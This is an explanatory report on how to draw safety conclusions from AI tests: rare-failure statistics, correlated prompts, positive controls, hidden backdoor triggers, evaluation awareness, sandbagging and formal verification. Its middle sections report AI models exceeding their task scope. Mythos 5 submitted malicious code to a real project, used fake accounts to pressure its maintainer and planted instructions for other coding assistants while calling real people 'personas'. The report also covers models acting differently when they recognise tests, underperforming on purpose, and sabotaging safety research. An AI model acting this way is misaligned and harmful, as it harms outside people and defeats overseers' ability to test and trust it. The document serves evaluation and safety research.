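In the top row, one failure is evidence that the model is safe, because a model that fails once in 100 prompts would fail about five times in 520. In the bottom row, a clean result is almost no evidence of safety, while one failure halves the odds that the model is safe. At a failure rate of about 1 in 750, a clean result raises those odds as much as one failure lowers them. For rarer harms, one failure shifts the odds more than a clean result does.

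These figures are about how often a model fails. If the question is whether the model can do something at all, such as write a working computer virus, one success nearly settles it. The only remaining doubt is whether the testers misjudged the result. If they would mistake a failure for a success 1 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100. No number of failed attempts is nearly as strong evidence that the model can't do it, because a model that can do it but rarely does would usually produce the same failures.

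### Prompts that resemble each other

All of these calculations assume independent trials. But people who build benchmarks often write one prompt and then vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which for groups of $m$ related prompts is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

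Suppose that AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, which is low. The design effect would be 3.4, so the 520 prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate would then rise from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. (This is a rough figure. Kaur recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.)

Measured design effects vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machine maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules, and results within a rule are so similar that the design effect is about 40. The whole benchmark therefore gives about as much information as 130 independent questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, and found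 a median design effect of 1.9. One pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mostly from a few subjects.

Repeated answers to the same question also provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models five times each, and calculated that the resulting 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Repetition is still useful because language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers to each prompt from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that relying on one answer per prompt would have misclassified about 7.5 percent of the prompts.

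Testers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were bad. The figures therefore give a failure rate per prompt, while users would be more interested in the rate per response.

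Graders can also create false confidence. Developers often have a second model judge whether an answer is harmful, and may ask it several times to be sure, but a model that misses a harmful answer once will usually miss it again. In tests on whether models can recognise correct answers, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings.

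If nobody knows how correlated the tests are, a longer run without failures can reduce confidence in the system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) proves that this eventually happens for some cautious assessors with weak prior evidence. They would expect a very long run without failures from an excellent system, but also from a mediocre one whose tests mostly repeat each other.

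### Positive controls

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system to find its faults. It usually adapts each attempt to the system's previous answer, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts. A second trial requires a fresh start, preferably with a different expert.

A campaign can be worth far more than a prompt if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose that a procedure finds harmful behaviour in 90 percent of unsafe models and in 10 percent of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is

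$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{unsafe})} = \frac{0.90}{0.10} = 9$$

A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match this for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Suppose another procedure also catches 90 percent of unsafe models but flags 85 percent of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. Five independent campaigns with this procedure give a combined ratio of 7.6, which is still less than one campaign of the first kind. A failure found by the second procedure is even weaker evidence, barely moving the odds, because the procedure flags most safe models too. A report that gave only the success rate against unsafe models would describe both procedures as 90 percent effective.

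These percentages are invented, and for a real procedure someone has to measure them. Measuring the first requires a positive control, a model known to contain the fault. If the red team can't find the fault there, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that none exists. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The second percentage is harder to measure because it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable.

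*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares these deliberately faulty models to mice that medical researchers give diseases in order to test treatments. For instance, researchers have trained models to behave harmfully only when a particular trigger appears, to see whether safety methods can detect this hidden backdoor.

But a control can be too easy to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a faulty model should reliably show the fault, remain as capable as the model it was made from, and not be identifiable by odd writing or unusual internal signals. Earlier projects had mostly measured only whether the fault was present. If training has also made the model odd in other ways, a red team may detect it by those oddities and then miss the same fault in a normal model. The control will also make the test look more effective than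 it is if the real target behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

The number of faulty models used as controls also matters. If a red team catches the fault in all ten, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 26 percent on its miss rate. If the miss rate is that high and the team flags 10 percent of safe models, the ratio for a campaign that finds nothing drops from 9 to about 3.5.

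### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Kaur's limits apply to tests that record only whether each prompt led to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces the harmful output, even if that probability is one in a million. They turn each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

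and use a result from the statistics of extremes. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above any given value should fall roughly in a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set.

The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk that Claude models would give out dangerous chemical and biological information across 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. This is useful to developers as an early warning but is weaker support for a promise of safety, because the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time across their tests of the worst prompt. The method also assumes that the larger set contains the same kind of prompts as the smaller one, and that milder versions of rare failures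 appear among the prompts already tested, which might not be true of a backdoor triggered only by one exact phrase.

Other methods use access to the model's internals. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) pushes the model towards unsafe answers by altering its internal signals, samples from the altered model, and corrects the count of unsafe answers for the alteration. The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed fewer samples, especially for rarer failures.

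In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) show how to prove a lower limit on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. A language model writes one short piece of text at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, so its possible answers form a branching tree. The researchers search the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful and add up the probabilities of those that do. The true chance of a harmful answer is at least this total, because the branches they didn't search may also contain harmful answers. A developer can use this method to prove that a model sometimes fails even when ordinary sampling has found no failures. The method can't show that the model is safe, because that would require an upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer.

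### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models existed. By the early 1990s, aviation authorities wanted some aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, and those systems increasingly ran on software. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and those mistakes may stay hidden until an unusual combination of events triggers them.

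Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing is much faster for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days. This doesn't help with flight control computers, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

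Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from the other direction, by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. For someone with no prior opinion, they used the formula

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

where $t_0$ is the length of the clean run. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million. To give the system an even chance of lasting a million hours after that test, the observer in one of their examples needed to have given it a 46 percent chance before the test began. The 1,000 hours supplied the other 4 points.

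They then looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong belief. A good development method provides only limited support. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should still see a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will fall short. A proof applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real machine. Combining several kinds of evidence is better than relying on one, but they did not expect a dramatic gain.

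They advised designing systems so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought the basic message still held. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers could be trusted. They argued that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence available, and complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

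### Evidence from before the test

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that good evidence about a design can greatly reduce the testing needed. They consider how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers. A standard calculation like the rule of three gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is 90 percent confident before the test that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million.

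Likelihood ratios explain the difference. A 95 percent probability is odds of 19 to 1. The confident assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the driving only has to supply a ratio of about 2.1. If the assessor had only 10 percent confidence at the start, or odds of 1 to 9, the driving would have to supply a ratio of 171. That takes 476 million miles, well above the standard figure. (The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Wherever the assessor has no stated opinion, it assumes the least favourable possibility.)

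The saving is real, but the assessor has to justify the 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification might come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. The backup does not use machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional methods. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper from the period of the Airbus A320, similarly recommended that engineers design a system from the start so that others can rigorously check it. A language model that answers any question from anyone has no obvious equivalent of stopping the car, although a developer could put a simpler filter around a few of its most dangerous uses.

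Strong prior beliefs also put an assessor's case at risk if the system fails. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), some prior beliefs make it impossible to restore the required confidence after a single failure, however long the system then runs without failing.

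## Tests the system may recognise as tests

The calculations for clean results assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases a system will meet in use. If they aren't, running more of the same tests may hardly help. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. Testers would rarely see a fault that appears only in snow, but an owner in a snowy region, who drives through snow on nearly every trip, would meet it routinely.

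A language model could have a fault of this kind that is much harder to find. If it behaves badly only when nothing suggests a test, testers could run it for years without seeing the fault, because their tests don't reproduce ordinary use.

### Triggers that are rare in tests

In Srivastava's model, a trigger is whatever sets off the bad behaviour. It appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of test cases and a larger share $\delta$ of cases in use. On all other cases, the unsafe system gives the same outputs as a safe one. A tester who draws $m$ test cases at random has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of never seeing the trigger.

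If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000, a test of 10,000 cases has about a 10 percent chance of including the trigger. A 95 percent chance requires about 300,000 cases, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Even then, a test with no failures puts an upper limit only on the failure rate in tests. The failure rate in use depends on $\delta$, which the test does not measure.

Srivastava turns this into a lower limit on the tester's error in estimating the risk in use:

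$$\text{expected error} \geq \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Here $L$ is the extra harm the unsafe model does when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models' risks in use differ by at least $\delta L$. A tester who never meets the trigger gets the same results from both, so any estimate must be wrong by at least half that gap for one of them. (The formula has a 4 rather than a 2 because one step of the proof is loose.)

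For example, suppose the trigger appears in half of all uses. The unsafe model always does harm when it appears and the safe model never does harm, so the true risk is either 50 percent or 0. After 10,000 tests with $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 100,000, the tester's estimate for one of the two models will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average. Better statistical methods can't reduce this error, because the necessary data are missing.

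### Triggers that someone has hidden

This limit applies to passive testers, who draw their cases at random. A red team that thinks of snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers triggers scattered over the possible inputs without any pattern, so that every attempt has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of success however the red team chooses it. But such triggers, and the harm they cause, would normally be as rare in use as in tests.

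A patternless trigger will be common in use only if someone puts it there. Srivastava describes a hypothetical case in which whoever controls the inputs in use marks each one with a secret key. Testers who lack the key, and have no other way to make valid marks, can't set off the bad behaviour with any realistic amount of computing. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

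Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor in a model during training. Their method borrows from digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. With a secret key, the supplier can alter an input slightly to change the model's answer. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one give different answers. For one simple family of models, they proved that even full access to the weights and training data would not reveal the backdoor. A buyer worried about such a supplier needs evidence about who trained the model and how.

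These theorems describe worst cases. They prove that someone could build such a model, but Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models work this way. They also assume the fault is completely hidden in ordinary tests, while a real model might show milder signs of it. Researchers have to observe real models to find out whether they behave differently in tests.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

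Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers can measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for. The two methods can give very different figures. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one set of simulated tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2 percent of runs, but identified the purpose in 45 percent when asked. The first figure leaves out any suspicion the model didn't write down, and the second may include suspicion that arose only because of the question.

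Models also sometimes treat real use as a possible test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. If a model raises this possibility far more often during a test, the test probably contains clues that real work does not.

Agents that can explore their surroundings may find many clues that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

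A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for safety only if it affects how the model behaves. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by altering whether models' written reasoning treated the situation as a test of alignment. The models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated it as a test than when it didn't. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

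A model that concludes the people and computers around it are simulated may misbehave in ways it would avoid if they were real. A test can therefore overestimate misbehaviour as well as underestimate it, depending on what the model thinks the test is for.

### The July 2026 incident

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of models' hacking skills. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

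In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, replayed the run to check whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue while a simulator generated the responses to its commands, so that nothing reached the internet. Separately,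 they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued attacking in all 25 runs, so its answers were a very poor guide to its actions. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

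Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Real developers commonly keep such files, so one is about as likely to appear in a real project as in a simulated one. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was synthetic, although it really was 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

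The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks. They had no access to the training details, so their evidence for this cause is indirect. They have much better evidence that the model's behaviour was not an honest mistake, because it kept attacking even when its own summary contradicted the supposed belief.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation because its testers have made the same mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

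### Two explanations for better behaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model didn't try, they looked in its reasoning for the main explanation.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not delivering |
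|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

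Two models have clean results, but the results aren't equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested. Either Anthropic's training improved or the models got better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

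Some arithmetic narrows the possibilities. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. Suppose that it never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60 percent of runs. To have even a 5 percent chance of a clean result, it would have to suspect a test in about 98 percent of runs. But if it attacks in only 5 percent of the runs where it suspects nothing, it would need to suspect a test in only about 80 percent. (This treats the runs as independent, which is generous with three runs per scenario.)

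The result is fairly good evidence that Opus 5.5 is less inclined to attack than Mythos 5, unless Opus 5.5 recognises nearly every test. It is much weaker evidence that the rate of attacks in real use is close to zero, since a rate of several percent could produce the same score.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before the model's release, OpenAI's models behaved worse from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra might attack less if it thought the targets were real.

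That possibility doesn't excuse the attacks, which were outside the task even in the simulation. Mythos 5 had also attacked a real person while calling him or her simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says nothing is real. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised deserves less weight, because a model that behaves well only in tests would also behave well there.

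### Low scores on tests of ability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. A low test score supports this only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. Failing to do so is called under-elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an early example. In a test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

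AISI found that letting agents use more computing power also changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A score therefore describes a model with a particular set of tools and computing limit, and anyone claiming that the model can't do something needs to state both.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. For misuse, they accept in principle that if testers are better than any likely attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, the testers' failure is evidence that attackers will fail too. Testers can have real advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, but those advantages may disappear if someone steals the weights. The argument doesn't work for a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

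Such a model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it could recognise a test of hacking skill and fail it, leading its developer to choose weaker security. Giving the model more attempts and better tools may not reveal its skill, because it can fail each time.

One response is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If its score jumps after it sees a few correct solutions, it probably had most of the ability already. AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a game where one team prepared models and another tried to pick out the ones that underperformed. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Fine-tuning therefore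 helped reveal what a model could do, but an improved score wasn't reliable evidence that the model had been sandbagging.

Fine-tuning also needs someone who can supply correct solutions. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write training examples of attacks that humans haven't discovered, so fine-tuning can't rule out abilities beyond those of the testers.

### Making tests harder to recognise

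Realistic tests are meant to raise the share of test cases that look like real use, which in Srivastava's terms means raising $\varepsilon$ towards $\delta$. If one test case in ten passes for real work, a set of about 30 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case. The earlier example needed 300,000. In November 2025, AISI described a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. When AISI later tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI still advised caution, partly because models were becoming more aware of being evaluated.

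Testers can check how realistic a test is by measuring how often the model suspects it is being tested, and can set aside results where that rate is too high. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason.

Replaying a real session removes many of the clues that it is a test, because the model starts from work that really happened. Researchers can also change one fact at a time, as in the AISI replays, to see which facts affect the outcome. But once the model acts, any response it needs has to be simulated. Replays also cover only the kinds of situation that have already come up, so a clean result is weak evidence of how the model will behave in a new use.

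White-box checks could in principle detect that a model recognises a test without relying on what it writes. If researchers then suppress the internal signals involved and the model still behaves well, its good behaviour is much less likely to be due to test awareness. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they have found the right signals.

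## Mathematical proofs about a system

Testing leaves nearly all possible inputs untried, no matter how many test cases people run. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range by proving a mathematical statement about the system.

An engineer first writes a model of the system, an exact description of what the system does with any input. For a program, this can be a description of how each machine instruction changes the computer's memory. The engineer then writes a specification, a precise statement of the property the system should have. Finally, the engineer proves that the model meets the specification for every input in scope, writing the proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq so that a computer can check each line.

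Suppose a program is meant to remove the minus sign from negative whole numbers. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value has no positive counterpart, and on most computers flipping its sign gives the same negative number back. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that value. Someone trying to prove that the result is never negative can't miss it, because the proof works only if the flipped number always fits in 32 bits. A complete proof would also rule out the rare triggers that random tests can miss, as in Srivastava's model.

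A checked proof is extremely strong evidence that a system has the property in the specification. If the property were false, the checker would accept the proof only because of a bug in the checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are therefore well suited to writing proofs, because a small, carefully checked program will reject any nonsense they write.

The software around the kernel, as that small program is called, can still mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in one of Lean's text-handling functions that made an absurdly short proof of the theorem look as though it had been checked. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

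### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Proofs about real software used to take enormous effort. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, a rate of about two lines of code per person per working day.

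In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. The researchers turned what each test checks into a property to prove.

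According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). This is valuable because attackers often use memory errors to take over a computer. Random testing could try only a negligible share of the possible inputs under 64 MB, since their number has more than 150 million digits.

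The proof assumes that the program runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions) with a fixed amount of memory, and that a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system behave as the researchers modelled them. It applies only to the code that this entry point reaches. An image library could have a proof of this kind and still decode every image incorrectly.

In some cases Claude had to patch the library before it could prove anything. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. The guarantee doesn't cover unpatched versions of the library, or the library running on a different kind of processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip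 (2026) presents what he believes is the first published proof about the behaviour of a complete x86 program of a common type running on Linux.

### The lines that people still have to read

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved properties of the code behind Signal, a private messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure". Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines, because the proof assistant's kernel checks them. But a mistake in the 26,000 lines could mean that the agents proved the wrong thing, and the kernel would not detect it.

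As a positive control, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the code, and the agents proved that each copy broke a security theorem. This shows that the specification was not so loose that any program would meet it, though two bugs are a small sample.

The theorems include forward secrecy, which keeps past messages private if a key leaks later. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proofs leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and attacks that exploit the program's timing or power use. The proofs also assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the program examined was a small command-line tool built on Signal's library. A Signal user can reasonably conclude that one-to-one messages are less likely to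 leak through a coding mistake in the verified part, though anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can still read them.

Now that AI models write the proofs, much of the remaining work is in the specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that getting the definitions and theorem statements into a form that people could audit took more human effort than the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise think the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models.

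A verified product can also fail through a part that its buyers never thought about. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component. Symbolic Software is a harsh critic of the company that makes the library. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people mean many different things by "formally verified", so a buyer should ask for the specification and the list of assumptions.

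### Proofs about neural networks

It is much harder to write a specification for a neural network that recognises wolves, because nobody has an exact definition of how a wolf looks in pixels. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. For an image $x$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, the network $f$ is locally robust if

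$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_k f_k(x') = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

for every image $x'$. Here $f_k(x)$ is the score that the network gives to label $k$, and the left-hand side limits how much any single pixel may change.

A verifier can prove this by calculating how far the changes could move each signal in the network. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, in which the right label beats the wrong one by

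$$m = 0.5 + \max(0, x) - x$$

The verifier needs to show that $m$ is always positive. Taking the worst value of each term separately gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 1, or −0.5, which is too low to prove this. But the two worst values can't occur together, so the verifier splits the problem by the sign of $x$. When $x$ is negative, $m$ is $0.5 - x$, which is more than 0.5. Otherwise the two terms cancel and $m$ is 0.5, so $m$ is positive in both cases.

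Each unit of the form $\max(0, x)$ whose input could be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce more than a billion. Good verifiers avoid examining most of these cases, but the computation required still limits the size of network they can handle. Verifiers can often prove robustness for image classifiers with up to a few million weights. An annual competition has also used VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, partly on problems where only a few pixels may change. The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16.

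The competition compares verifiers on standard problems and hardware. The 2025 round had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon.

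The main problem is that local robustness has little to do with harm, and a larger verifier would not fix that. A network that labels every picture "wolf" is perfectly robust, since no change to any picture alters its answer. The wolf program from earlier could be robust too. It calls a husky in snow a wolf, and a proof might show that no pixel change within $\varepsilon$ alters that answer. The proof would not cover putting snow behind a husky, which changes the pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$.

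Researchers can also count how many test images a network labels both correctly and robustly. This count rules out the network that always answers "wolf". But it is an average over a sample of images, so distribution shift can undermine it just as it undermines ordinary accuracy.

A proof about a network is more useful when the network's inputs are physical quantities, because the proof can then be evidence about a real hazard. One long-standing set of problems uses small networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks' inputs include the distance and speed of another aircraft. Verifiers have proved that some of these networks never indicate that the way is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. To prove that the aircraft won't collide, someone would also have to model the sensors, how the drone responds to the network's advice,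 and how the other aircraft moves.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend proofs from programs to their effects on the world. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
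- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society decides this collectively.
- The *verifier* provides a certificate that anyone can audit, showing that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The certificate doesn't have to be a proof that nothing can go wrong. A proven upper limit on the probability of harm also qualifies.

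The verifier can check each output, such as a plan or a piece of code, before anyone acts on it, instead of analysing the AI system's neural network. An AI system could then be guaranteed safe even though nobody understood it, and the limits on the size of neural network that verifiers can analyse would matter much less.

The obvious objection is that the hard part of the safety claim has moved into the world model and the specification, where nobody has proved anything. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for part of this problem. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps will really be safe with probability at least

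$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

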